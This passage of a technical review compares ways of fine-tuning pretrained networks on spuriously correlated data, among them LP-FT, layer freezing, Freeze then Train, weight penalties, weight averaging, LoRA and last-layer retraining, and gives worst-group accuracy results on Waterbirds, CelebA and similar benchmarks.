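| DomainNet | 80.1 | 45.2 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.9 | 87.5 | 0.79 |

Linear probing was more accurate than full fine-tuning on the two datasets where LP-FT hardly changed the features. Living-17 is an especially easy case because its images come from ImageNet, the dataset used to pretrain the network. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning changed the features even more than LP-FT did (similarity of 0.68) and was more accurate than probing.

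MultiNLI is the opposite extreme. Ordinary fine-tuning on its biased data beat even a head trained on balanced data with BERT's frozen features by 29 points, so a probe would do badly even if it ignored negation words.

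## Linear probing first, then fine-tuning

LP-FT is meant to improve the pretrained features without distorting them, by letting them change only once the head is good. Practitioners were already using the method as a heuristic when Kumar and colleagues proposed it to improve accuracy on shifted data.

### The procedure

1. Run the training images through the pretrained extractor and fit a linear head on the features, usually by logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights.
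2. Choose the strength of the penalty by accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution.
3. Attach this head to the network, unfreeze the extractor and train all the weights at a low learning rate.
4. Choose the learning rate and the stopping point by accuracy on the same held-out data.

The held-out data have the same bias as the training set, so steps 2 and 4 can favor a model that uses the spurious cue.

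The published settings vary a lot, as these two examples show:

| Experiment | Probing stage | Fine-tuning stage | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, ImageNet | 5 epochs, learning rate 0.01 to 0.1 | 5 epochs, 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10 epochs, 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| Trivedi and colleagues, DomainNet | 200 epochs, learning rate 30 | 20 epochs, 0.0000003 | 20 epochs, 0.0003 |

The learning rate for the whole network is ten times lower than in plain fine-tuning on ImageNet and a thousand times lower on DomainNet. Trivedi and colleagues found that LP-FT worked acceptably only with such low rates and with the batch normalization layers frozen. These layers rescale a network's activations using running averages of their mean and variance. Unless the layers are frozen, the averages drift towards the new data, which changes the features even if the learning rate is almost zero.

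### Why a good head protects the features

In the linear model of Kumar and colleagues, each training example changes the feature extractor in proportion to the prediction error on that example. A head trained by linear probing starts fine-tuning with small errors, so the extractor changes less.

Proposition 3.7 in their paper covers the extreme case where the pretrained features are perfect, up to a rotation. It also assumes that the training data are neither too closely aligned with the features nor orthogonal to them. Under these assumptions, fine-tuning from a random head has some error on shifted data throughout training, while LP-FT has none.

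With perfect features, probing finds exactly the right head, so the error is zero on every training example. All gradients are then zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. In the example with one core feature, B = (1, 0), LP-FT therefore stays at the probe's predictor, (1, 0), while plain fine-tuning ends at (0.854, 0.146).

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because probing alone would do just as well. The reason to use LP-FT is that imperfect features need some adjustment, but Kumar and colleagues could not prove an upper limit on its error in that setting. They describe the proposition as a first step.

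### Results on the ten shifts

LP-FT averaged 85.7% on new data from the training distributions, compared with 85.1% for fine-tuning and 82.9% for probing. On shifted data it averaged 68.9%, compared with 59.3% and 66.2%. The table compares it with the better of the other two methods on each shift, except that it averages the four ImageNet test sets:

| Shift | Better of the other two | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|
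| CIFAR-10 to STL | 85.1 (probing) | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 (fine-tuning) | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | 63.2 (probing) | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | 82.2 (probing) | 82.6 |
| DomainNet | 79.7 (probing) | 80.7 |
| Satellite images | 36.6 (probing) | 36.8 |
| ImageNet, four test sets | 58.1 (probing) | 60.6 |

Linear probing alone achieves most of LP-FT's ten-point gain over fine-tuning on shifted data. On Entity-30, Living-17, DomainNet and the satellite images, LP-FT is within a point of the probe. Its clearest advantage is that it makes this gain without losing accuracy on the training distribution. The exception is again the satellite images, where LP-FT reached 51.8% on new images from the training region, compared with 56.5% for fine-tuning.

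Higher accuracy on the training distribution does not explain LP-FT's gain over fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues chose one checkpoint from each method's CIFAR-10 training so that both scored 97.2% on that distribution. On STL, the LP-FT checkpoint scored 90.2% and the fine-tuning checkpoint scored 81.8%.

However, Trivedi and colleagues found LP-FT slightly worse than fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, using the same kind of pretrained network as Kumar and colleagues. LP-FT averaged 86.8% over STL and CIFAR-10.1 and fine-tuning averaged 87.5%, compared with 92.1% and 87.4% for Kumar and colleagues. The fine-tuning scores almost agree, so the difference lies in LP-FT, perhaps in its learning rates. Both groups found LP-FT far ahead of fine-tuning on Living-17 and DomainNet.

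The features also moved much less, as the theory predicts. On Living-17, LP-FT moved them an average distance of 0.0011 for images from the training distribution and 0.0009 for shifted ones, nearly 20 times less than fine-tuning did. The reduction was about 9-fold on the satellite images and 100-fold on Entity-30. Some of it may come from the lower learning rate rather than the better head, and these comparisons don't separate the two.

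### The size of the head

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found another reason the features change less. Probing makes the head's weights very large, so small changes in the features can produce large changes in the network's outputs.

Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which approximates a network by assuming that its outputs change linearly with its weights near the starting point. Let δᵢ be the difference between the correct label of training example i and the predicted probabilities, η the learning rate, and V the starting head, now a matrix with one row per class. After one pass through the data,

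change in features = η · Σ K(x, xᵢ) Vᵀ δᵢ

change in outputs = η · Σ [P(x, xᵢ) + V K(x, xᵢ) Vᵀ] δᵢ

K measures how much a weight update made for xᵢ also changes the features of x. P depends only on how similar the pretrained features of x and xᵢ are, and linear probing also uses it. The head V appears once in the change in features but twice in the part of the output change that comes from the features. Doubling the head therefore doubles the movement of the features but quadruples its effect on the outputs, so the features move only half as far for the same effect.

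The head grows during probing because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident. With the features frozen, the model can only become more confident by enlarging the head. On RTE, a small dataset of sentence pairs, probing raised the norm of the head from 0.78 to 31.0. Plain fine-tuning, which also adjusts the features, left it at 0.78.

Tomihari and Sato tested this with RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on 13 text classification datasets. On CB, another set of sentence pairs, feature changes accounted for about 20% of the initial output change in plain fine-tuning and nearly all of it in LP-FT. So LP-FT does rely on changing the extractor, even though it changes the features less. When they rescaled the head before fine-tuning, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. At the same head size, LP-FT still changed the features less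 than plain fine-tuning did, which suggests that the accuracy of the probed head matters too.

A large head can also make a model overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 64 points for LP-FT and 53 for fine-tuning, though the average gaps were almost equal at about 21 points. Dividing all outputs by a constant chosen on validation data reduced the average gap to about 5 points for both. This correction doesn't change the predicted classes, so it can't help a minority group that the model misclassifies.

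Small feature changes don't prove that the model still relies on its pretrained features in the same way. Anguita and colleagues' theory predicts that a large new head pushes a network towards ignoring what it learned in pretraining. This can happen even when the features barely change, because a large head can turn a tiny change in them into a quite different prediction. The NTK analysis covers only one pass through the data and assumes the network is linear in its weights, so it may not describe later training.

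### What a biased probe passes on

All of this assumes that the probe finds a good head. On spuriously correlated data, the probe may find a head that fits the training set by using the spurious cue. The training errors are then small, so fine-tuning does little to correct the head's reliance on that cue.

In the example with one core and one spurious feature, suppose the two always agree in training and the frozen representation encodes the spurious feature at half the strength of the core feature. The linear probe then outputs 0.60 on a conflicting example whose target is 1. Because the probe already has zero training error, fine-tuning changes nothing, and LP-FT also outputs 0.60 however strong the spurious feature is in the raw input. Plain fine-tuning gave between 0.46 and −0.13, so LP-FT does better here.

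Now suppose the frozen features represent the cue at twice the strength of the core property, while the two are equally strong in the input. The probe outputs −0.60, and LP-FT leaves that output unchanged. Plain fine-tuning would end at −0.58, which is hardly better. LP-FT prevents fine-tuning from adding reliance on the cue, but it can't remove the reliance the probe has already learned.

A few minority examples leave errors for the fine-tuning stage to correct. In a two-class dataset where the cue is right 95% of the time, a probe that uses only the cue would give the indicated class a probability of 0.95, so its error would be 0.05 on each majority example and 0.95 on each minority example. The minority would then account for half of the total error, compared with 5% if the head gave each class a probability of 0.5. At a correlation of 99%, the minority would still account for half, but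 the total error would be only about a fifth as large, and at 100% there would be no minority examples.

This may explain the Dominoes results, where LP-FT did 5 points better than the probe at 95% correlation but slightly worse at 99% and 100%. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that some change to the features helps when the correlation is moderate and the probe is suitable, but increases reliance on the simple feature when the correlation is extreme.

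The head also determines which features change. In the linear model, the update to each feature is proportional to the head's weight on it, so a feature the probe ignores gets no update at first. Trivedi and colleagues argue similarly that in deep networks, a probe that relies on simple features may leave no gradient in the directions that contain complex ones. The core features then don't improve, but may not get worse either. An LP-FT model could therefore rely heavily on the background and still have bird features that a refitted head can use.

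### Modified probes

If the reliance on simple features starts in the probe, one can try to reduce it there. Trivedi and colleagues tried three ways to do this, all of which need little compute because they leave the extractor frozen and change only how the head learns.

The adversarial probe uses virtual adversarial training, which looks for the small change to each image's feature vector that most alters the predicted probabilities, and penalizes the size of that alteration. The uncertainty-driven probe instead looks for the small change that makes the prediction least certain, and trains on the changed features. Both are meant to produce a classifier with a wide margin, on the theory that small changes easily alter the predictions of a classifier that depends on one simple feature. The averaged probe (a "soup") trains 5 to 20 sparse linear heads together and averages their weights, in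 the hope that different heads use different features.

On Dominoes, LP-FT with a modified probe scored at least 2 points higher on images with random digits than ordinary LP-FT, and at least 20 points higher than plain fine-tuning. This was true at all three correlation levels. On the three ordinary datasets, the accuracies on shifted test data were:

| Method | Living-17 | DomainNet | CIFAR-10 |
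|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 71.7 | 45.2 | 87.5 |
| LP-FT, ordinary probe | 82.6 | 79.9 | 86.8 |
| LP-FT, adversarial probe | 82.5 | 80.1 | 89.0 |
| LP-FT, uncertainty-driven probe | 82.7 | 79.7 | 88.5 |
| LP-FT, averaged probe | 81.6 | 80.1 | 88.9 |

The modified probes help by about two points on CIFAR-10 and make little difference on the other two datasets. LP-FT also changes the pretrained features most on CIFAR-10. But LP-FT with the modified probes changes them about as much as ordinary LP-FT does, so less distortion can't be the main reason for the gain.

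Trivedi and colleagues also tried an ordinary probe followed by adversarial or uncertainty-driven fine-tuning. On Dominoes, this did worse than modifying the probe, by up to 4 points for the uncertainty-driven method. This supports their view that it is better to deal with the cue before the features start to change.

The two-point gain is small compared with the 18 points of worst-group accuracy that Kirichenko and colleagues gained on Waterbirds by refitting the head on balanced data. Modifying the probe adds no information about which feature is core. It only makes it harder to rely on a single simple feature, which helps if the spurious cue is simpler than the core feature.

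### When a feature is missing

A linear probe can also be a poor starting point for fine-tuning on unbiased data if the pretrained features are incomplete. Boursier and Flammarion studied this in September 2026 with their two-layer network, which starts with 20 features of the target and has to learn one more.

While that feature is missing, the best head on the frozen features compensates by giving the other 20 slightly too much weight. If all the features are orthogonal and equally important, each weight works out from their formulas to 1.045 instead of 1. Once the network starts learning the missing feature, these weights have to come down. In LP-FT the hidden layer trains at the same rate as the head, so the old features change during this correction.

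In the main simulation, LP-FT did well at first and reached its lowest test error after about 160 epochs, before it had properly learned the new feature. By epoch 5,000 it had learned the feature to some extent, but its test error had risen because the old features were distorted about as much as in full fine-tuning. This distortion was enough to hurt the predictions even though the old features still had a cosine similarity of roughly 99.7% with the correct ones.

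Two other methods learned the new feature and largely kept the old ones. One trained the head with a learning rate 1,000 times higher than the hidden layer's, so the head could adjust before the features moved. The other penalized the squared distance between the hidden weights and their pretrained values. Both needed many more epochs than LP-FT to reach their best results. The penalty worked much worse when it also covered the head.

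Kumar and colleagues found the reverse order on Living-17. On the shifted images, LP-FT beat a tenfold head learning rate by 2.2 points and a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights by 2.6 points. The results don't really conflict, because they multiplied the head's learning rate by far less (10 rather than 1,000) and trained for only 20 epochs, with early stopping. Living-17 also requires hardly any new features, so it doesn't test how well a method learns missing ones.

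Boursier and Flammarion's result shows that a good probe doesn't protect the features permanently, and that stopping early can preserve them but leaves the network without what it was missing. It is uncertain how much this matters in practice, because their inputs are random numbers rather than images and the simulation starts with 20 exactly correct features. When they pretrained a network normally and fine-tuned it on ten of its old features plus a new one, LP-FT still distorted the features, but less than full fine-tuning did.

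The simulation has no spurious cue either, so it provides no direct evidence about worst-group accuracy. But the compensation it shows could be worse on biased data. If a network can't yet recognize a collapsed lung, a probe will rely on whatever else predicts the label, and a visible chest drain predicts it well. Fine-tuning would then have to learn the core feature when the cue already explains most of the labels.

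### Few tests on group benchmarks

LP-FT has had little testing on group benchmarks such as Waterbirds and CelebA. Kumar and colleagues used none of the four standard ones in the paper that proposed LP-FT, and neither did Trivedi and colleagues. The most direct evidence still comes from Dominoes.

The three-way split of the error suggests that LP-FT can help only to a limited extent there. LP-FT is meant to reduce damage to the features, but fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA mostly improved them, and the loss came from the head. LP-FT can reduce the head's share only if a probe fitted on the biased data relies less on the cue than a fine-tuned head does. On CelebA, a linear probe on CLIP's features reached only 28.3% accuracy on the worst group, which would be a poor starting point. LP-FT can help more when biased labels cause fine-tuning to damage the features, as in Ye and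 colleagues' Waterbirds experiments with high core noise.

A fair test would also need the same optimizer for every method. In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned seven pretrained models on five shifts, including Waterbirds. Switching from SGD to AdamW, which scales each weight's updates separately, raised average accuracy on the shifted data from 72.0% to 76.0%. This 4-point gain is larger than LP-FT's 2.7-point lead over linear probing on the original ten shifts.

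## Freezing some weights or holding them near their pretrained values

LP-FT limits how far the features move only indirectly, by starting fine-tuning from a good head. A developer can also limit the change directly by freezing some layers or features, penalizing distance from the pretrained weights, averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones after training, or allowing only simple changes to the weights. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, a workshop talk, argues that tuning selected parts of a model can preserve what it learned in pretraining. Most tests of these methods used general distribution shifts, so the evidence on worst-group accuracy is patchy.

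### Choosing which layers to train

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained one block of a network's layers at a time and froze all the others, which they call surgical fine-tuning. They first trained the whole network on the original, biased training set, then used surgical fine-tuning to adapt it with a small labeled sample from the target distribution, the kind of data they would test it on. For Waterbirds and CelebA, this sample had 400 images, 100 from each group, so the method needs group labels, as DFR does.

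The table compares training all the weights on the small sample with training only the best block. Auto-RGN is a rule for choosing layers automatically.

| Target data | Before adapting | All weights | Best block only | Which block | Auto-RGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | First | 81.4 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | First | 51.2 |
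| Living-17, new subtypes | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | Middle | 93.5 |
| Entity-30, new subtypes | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | Middle | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-10, labels swapped | 0.0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | Last layer | 87.7 |
| Waterbirds, equal groups | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | Last layer | 88.0 |
| CelebA, equal groups | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | Last layer | 82.2 |

Lee and colleagues call all of these average accuracies, but the Waterbirds and CelebA figures look like worst-group accuracies. The unadapted networks scored far below 50%, which is what a classifier that used only the background would average on four equal groups.

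The balanced sample matters much more than the choice of layers. On Waterbirds, training all the weights on this sample raised accuracy by 56 points, and training only the last layer raised it by 58. The two-point difference is about as large as the uncertainty over three runs. Training only the last layer has a clearer advantage on CelebA, at four points.

A simple example explains the pattern across shifts. If a corruption multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A, changing the first layer from B to BA⁻¹ can undo it, and the rest of the network then works as before. A new head may not be able to undo it, because the frozen layers may already have lost the information it needs. If the inputs stay the same and only their relation to the label changes, a new head is enough. Waterbirds fits this second case as long as the features still describe the bird well and the head gives them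 too little weight, as the results from refitting the head in earlier sections showed.

Lee and colleagues also prove that, for a two-layer linear network and a small target sample, training only the first layer can reach zero error where full fine-tuning can't. In their example, the head is already right, but full fine-tuning changes it to fit the new inputs, so it no longer suits directions the sample doesn't cover. Kumar and colleagues described the same distortion, but starting from a random head instead of a good one. The advantage of freezing depends on the sample being small. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the gap between training the first block and training everything shrank as the sample grew.

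Finding the best block by trial takes one training run per block. Auto-RGN takes a single run. For each tensor of weights or biases θ with gradient g, it computes the relative gradient norm

RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

At every epoch, the rule rescales these ratios to between 0 and 1 and multiplies each tensor's learning rate by its ratio. Layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights then learn fastest, and the others barely change. When Lee and colleagues added noise to one block of a network, the rule gave that block the highest learning rates. It had the best average rank among the single-run methods, but it scored exactly the same as full fine-tuning on Waterbirds and CelebA, so it doesn't identify the last layer as the one to tune when the problem is a spurious cue.

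Retraining the last layer isn't always best for group data either. Lee and colleagues adapted a CLIP vision transformer to satellite images of Africa with 62 labeled images. Retraining only the last layer raised accuracy from 35.5% to 36.9%, while tuning all weights raised it to 38.9% and tuning only the last three attention blocks raised it to 44.9%. The features apparently had to change here, though the last-layer result varied by several points between runs.

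These experiments show which layers to repair after training on biased data, but not which layers to freeze during that training when no balanced sample is available.

### Freezing some features and training a second copy

Freeze then Train, the algorithm that Ye and colleagues derived from their theory of noise, freezes features instead of layers. It has five steps:

1. Run the training images through the pretrained extractor and find the principal components of the features, which are the directions in which they vary most.
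2. Keep the leading components as a chosen share of the final features (25% by default), and freeze them together with the extractor that computes them.
3. Make a second copy of the pretrained extractor that supplies the remaining features.
4. Put one new head on both sets of features, then train the head and the second copy on the biased data with ERM.
5. Discard the head and fit a new one on held-out data.

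For a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, the default share is 512 frozen features and 1,536 trained ones. The first two steps use no labels, so wrong labels can't influence which features the method preserves. The finished model is twice as large as an ordinary one, but each epoch takes about as long because training updates only one copy.

Ye and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, the error after refitting the head approaches the lowest possible error for almost any combination of core and spurious noise. The result requires more than k frozen features, where k is the number of highest-variance directions in the core inputs that together contain the core information. It also requires the variance in those directions to exceed both kinds of noise.

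One might think that this works because principal components isolate the core feature, but they don't. Take the earlier example with core noise of 0.3 and spurious noise of 0.1, where ERM ends with the mixture 0.1c + 0.9s of the core feature c and the spurious feature s. The two features are strongly correlated in training, so the first principal component is also a mixture, roughly 0.49c + 0.51s. But it is a different mixture, and a head that has access to both can subtract one from the other:

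2.32 · (0.49c + 0.51s) − 1.32 · (0.1c + 0.9s) ≈ c

With a refitted head, the deployment error is 0.538 using the ERM feature alone, 0.101 using the principal component alone, and 0.090, the minimum, using both. The method would fail if the two mixtures were the same, which is why the guarantee includes the word "almost".

On Waterbirds, Ye and colleagues varied the frozen share from none, which is ordinary ERM, to all. These are worst-group accuracies after refitting the head, with groups defined by background alone as in their other experiments:

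| Share of features frozen | No core noise | 6% core noise | 10% core noise | Mean of six noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ERM) | 95.0 | 90.8 | 87.6 | 91.4 |
| 25% | 94.5 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| 50% | 94.8 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 93.6 |
| 75% | 94.6 | 93.3 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
| 100% | 93.2 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 92.9 |

At 10% core noise, the default setting scores 92.4% and ERM scores 87.6%. Freezing everything scores slightly higher, at 93.1%, so the trained copy adds nothing under heavy noise. Without noise, ERM is best, and freezing everything scores 1.8 points lower. The algorithm's advantage is that a developer who doesn't know the noise level can freeze half of the features and stay within one point of the best result in all three noise columns.

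The gains were smaller on CelebA, where Freeze then Train averaged 94.5% over the six noise levels and ERM averaged 94.2%. On Dominoes, Freeze then Train averaged 78.1% and ERM 74.0% over 25 combinations of core and spurious noise. Ye and colleagues also tested three general distribution shifts, in which the test images come from a new source or have a new style. Freeze then Train beat ERM by 2.3 to 2.8 points on each.

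Two other methods, which concentrate training on examples the model finds hard, did badly on Waterbirds with noisy labels. Mislabeled images are also hard, so these methods emphasize them. One of the methods, CVaR-DRO, scored 77.8% at every noise level from 6% upward. That is the share of landbirds among the test images, so its refitted head was probably classifying every bird as a landbird.

All of these scores depend on the last step, so they don't apply if a developer has no suitable data for a new head. Freeze then Train reduces the damage to the features, but the head from step 4 learns from biased data and can rely on the background as much as any other head.

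### Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights

A simpler way to limit change is to add a penalty to the training loss. The common version, L2-SP, uses the squared distance from the pretrained weights W₀:

loss + (λ/2) · ‖W − W₀‖²

In the simulation by Boursier and Flammarion, such a penalty largely preserved old features while the network learned a new one. The results on group benchmarks are less encouraging. Lee and colleagues penalized the absolute size of the weight changes, which worked better for them than penalizing the squared size. On their balanced samples, this method scored 87.6% on Waterbirds and 82.6% on CelebA, compared with 88.0% and 82.2% for full fine-tuning. Their penalty kept the weights near those of a network already trained on biased data, so the test doesn't show what a penalty would do during the biased training itself.

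Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, worked out what several such methods do when the image encoder is a linear map. Their formulas give the share of the pretrained solution that training replaces in each direction. Let s² measure how strongly the fine-tuning images vary in a direction:

| Method | Share replaced | With λ = 1 and s² = 9 | With λ = 1 and s² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
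| Plain fine-tuning | 1 wherever the data vary at all | 100% | 100% |
| L2-SP | s² / (s² + λ) | 90% | 9% |
| Self-distillation | 1 / (1 + λ) | 50% | 50% |

Self-distillation penalizes changes in the features of the training images rather than in the weights. All three methods leave directions that are absent from the training data unchanged. The distance penalty protects the pretrained solution least in the directions where the training images vary most, which may well include the background on a dataset like Waterbirds.

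Asadollahzadeh and colleagues tested this on coloured digits. They pretrained a small image encoder and text encoder on grey digits paired with descriptions such as "the digit 7", then fine-tuned the image encoder on a task with a colour cue. In 95% of the images, digits 0 to 4 were red and digits 5 to 9 were blue. Plain fine-tuning reached 98.5% accuracy on the new task, but accuracy on the original grey digits dropped from 96.8% to 59.0%, a loss of about 38 points. The loss was 13.6 points with L2-SP, 1.8 points with distillation from the pretrained model, and 0.1 points with distillation from a moving average of the model's own weights during training.

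The experiment measures forgetting of the old task, not accuracy on digits in the "wrong" colour, so it has no worst-group result. The drop to 59.0% also may not mean that the image encoder lost information about the digits' shapes, because the frozen text encoder served as the classifier and a refitted head might have recovered much of the loss.

Their full method, TRACER, distills from an average over the whole training path, weighted towards its beginning and end. A more common teacher, the exponential moving average, gradually becomes identical to the model being trained and so constrains it less and less. TRACER's teacher continues to constrain the model throughout a training run of normal length. They prove that in the linear model, TRACER converges to the best solution for the new task in every direction the data cover and keeps the pretrained solution in the others.

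That proof does not show that TRACER helps on biased data, because by the paper's formula plain fine-tuning ends at the same point. If the best fit to the training set uses a spurious cue, TRACER approaches a solution that uses it too. Any advantage over plain fine-tuning must come from stopping before convergence or from the non-linear layers of a real network.

On ImageNet the advantage is substantial. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 and averaged its accuracy over four shifted test sets:

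| Method | ImageNet | Average of four shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no fine-tuning | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.8 | 57.1 |
| L2-SP | 82.9 | 57.3 |
| Distillation from the pretrained model | 82.1 | 59.6 |
| LP-FT | 82.1 | 59.4 |
| TRACER | 82.8 | 65.5 |

The distance penalty made almost no difference, while TRACER gained more than eight points over plain fine-tuning without losing accuracy on ImageNet. But these tests involve general distribution shifts, and only the digits have a known spurious cue.

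### Averaging the weights after training

WiSE-FT, introduced in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), leaves fine-tuning alone and corrects the result afterwards. It averages each weight of the fine-tuned model with the same weight of the zero-shot model:

W = (1 − α) · W_zero-shot + α · W_fine-tuned

With α = 0.5, this raised the average accuracy of BASIC-L, a large image-text model, by over 7 points on five shifts derived from ImageNet, compared with the fine-tuned model. Accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by 0.4 points.

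Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned models may help because they rely on different spurious features, and averaging dilutes each of them. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) gives an example in which the pretrained model has learned two core and four spurious features, and the fine-tuned model one core and six spurious features. The fine-tuned model has more useful features on the training distribution (seven against six), but it does worse when the spurious ones are no longer predictive. The average of the two can do better than either.

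The explanation assumes many spurious features that fail independently. Waterbirds has one dominant spurious cue, and zero-shot CLIP already makes many errors on its worst group. If the fine-tuned model makes those errors for the same reason, averaging can't cancel them.

*Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) contains the closest test on group benchmarks. Its version of WiSE-FT trains only a linear classifier on CLIP's features with ERM and combines the classifier's outputs with the zero-shot predictions, so the test provides little evidence about averaging whole networks. The paper's own method trains an adapter on the frozen features, with an extra loss that pulls together examples of the same class that CLIP represents differently. This method beat the next best one by an average of 12.4 points in worst-group accuracy with CLIP's ResNet-50 and 4.1 points with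 ViT-L/14.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the form of the change. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted way to fine-tune a small number of parameters, and gives its formula as

W′ = W₀ + γ · BA

The original matrix W₀ stays frozen, γ is a constant, and training changes only B and A. If W₀ has 1,024 rows and columns, it contains about a million weights, while B and A with a rank of 4 have 8,192 in total. The product BA can be large, but it can change the layer's output in at most four independent directions.

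LoRA is usually enough for good average accuracy. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on two sizes of vision transformer and finds no distinguishable difference, even when LoRA trains only 0.26% of the larger model's weights. Full fine-tuning varied about twice as much between runs. The comparison doesn't include a worst-group measure.

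There is little reason to expect a low-rank constraint to stop a model from learning a spurious cue. In the linear model of Kumar and colleagues, a training example changes the extractor by a multiple of v xᵀ, which has rank one. The distortion in the two-coordinate example was a single rank-one change, so even a rank-one adapter could have made it. A dominant cue is also a simple pattern that a few directions can represent.

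*FiLoRA* (2026) found direct evidence for this by removing spurious features from the input and checking whether a model's predictions stayed the same. Models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning both gave unstable predictions, so both had relied heavily on those features. Predictions were much more stable with the paper's own adapter, which explicitly regulates which features the model uses.

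*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) introduces GRASP, which needs no group labels and is meant to constrain the direction of the change instead of its rank. GRASP first fine-tunes with ordinary LoRA and extracts one direction of change per adapted layer, assuming the spurious cue dominates that direction. It then discards that model and fine-tunes again from the pretrained weights, removing the extracted direction from every gradient.

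GRASP's theory assumes that the cue is simple and the real task is complex. If the task's share of the change is spread over r directions, removing one of them loses at most a fraction of that share on the order of 1/√r. This loss is small when the task needs a hundred directions, but not when it needs four. If the core feature is as simple as the cue, the extracted direction could contain much of both the feature and the cue.

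The choice of loss function seems to matter more than the number of trainable weights. Zhu and colleagues' group correction improves worst-group accuracy while training less than 0.01% of the foundation model's parameters. It also works with adapters and with prompt tuning, which trains only part of the model's input.

### When the weights should change more

All of these limits rely on the pretrained model already having the core features, since a frozen layer can't learn a missing one. On CelebA and MultiNLI, fine-tuning on biased data greatly improved the networks' features, and holding the weights near their pretrained values would have lost some of that improvement.

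Higher learning rates may also make a model rely less on a spurious cue. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on biased data at many learning rates and found that higher rates generally gave better accuracy when the cue no longer predicted the label. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across learning rates, using worst-group accuracy for CelebA and average accuracy on uncorrelated test data for the other datasets.

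| Data and network | Starting weights | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ResNet-18 | Random | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| Photographs joined with digits, ResNet-18 | Random | 26.2 | 47.5 |
| Two digits side by side, ResNet-50 | Random | 42.0 | 95.7 |
| CelebA, Swin Transformer | Pretrained on ImageNet | 40.9 | 48.2 |

They trace the effect to confident mistakes. Early in training, a network that relies on the cue misclassifies the minority examples. A large learning rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so it makes these wrong predictions with high confidence, and the minority examples dominate the gradient.

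If 5% of the examples belong to the minority and the network uses only the cue, the minority accounts for 13% of the total prediction error when the network's scores for the two classes differ by 1, 51% when they differ by 3, and 89% when they differ by 5. Large score differences therefore have almost the same effect on training as reweighting the data in favor of the minority. According to Barsbey and colleagues, a network trained with a small learning rate can keep using the cue and memorize the minority examples.

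Most of this evidence comes from networks with no pretrained features to lose. The only pretrained network Barsbey and colleagues tested was a Swin Transformer, which they fine-tuned on CelebA and Waterbirds. Higher learning rates helped on both datasets, so the finding carries over to pretrained weights, but the seven-point gain on CelebA is much smaller than most of the other gains.

That gain also spans learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.0001. The highest is only ten times the rate that Asadollahzadeh and colleagues used for CLIP with the same optimizer, and the lowest is a hundredth of it. The gain may therefore reflect the drawbacks of very low rates as much as the benefits of high ones. This matters for LP-FT, which relies on low rates to protect the features.

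The gain also doesn't show that the features improved, because each model kept the head it was trained with. Barsbey and colleagues found that individual neurons responded more selectively to the classes at higher learning rates, but a head that weights the features better could explain the whole gain. At the best learning rate, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was still only 48.2%, about 40 points below what Kirichenko and colleagues reached by refitting the head of a ResNet-50.

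## Retraining the last layer after fine-tuning

Last-layer retraining leaves fine-tuning unchanged and corrects the head afterwards, whereas freezing layers or penalizing distance from the pretrained model constrains the feature extractor while it learns from biased data. Retraining takes only minutes, because one can store the features once and fit a linear layer to them. Getting the data is harder, because deep feature reweighting (DFR) requires someone to identify the spurious cue, label it on held-out examples and find enough examples that break the correlation.

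### Balanced groups, balanced classes or neither

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested how much of this labeling is necessary. They fitted new heads on half of each benchmark's validation set, using its natural proportions, equal classes or equal groups. The last of these is their own version of DFR. For comparison, they also trained a whole network on the training and held-out data together, with equal classes. These are the worst-group accuracies, with CivilComments in its four-group version:

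| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New head, natural proportions | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| New head, equal classes | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| New head, equal groups | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |
| Whole network, equal classes | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |

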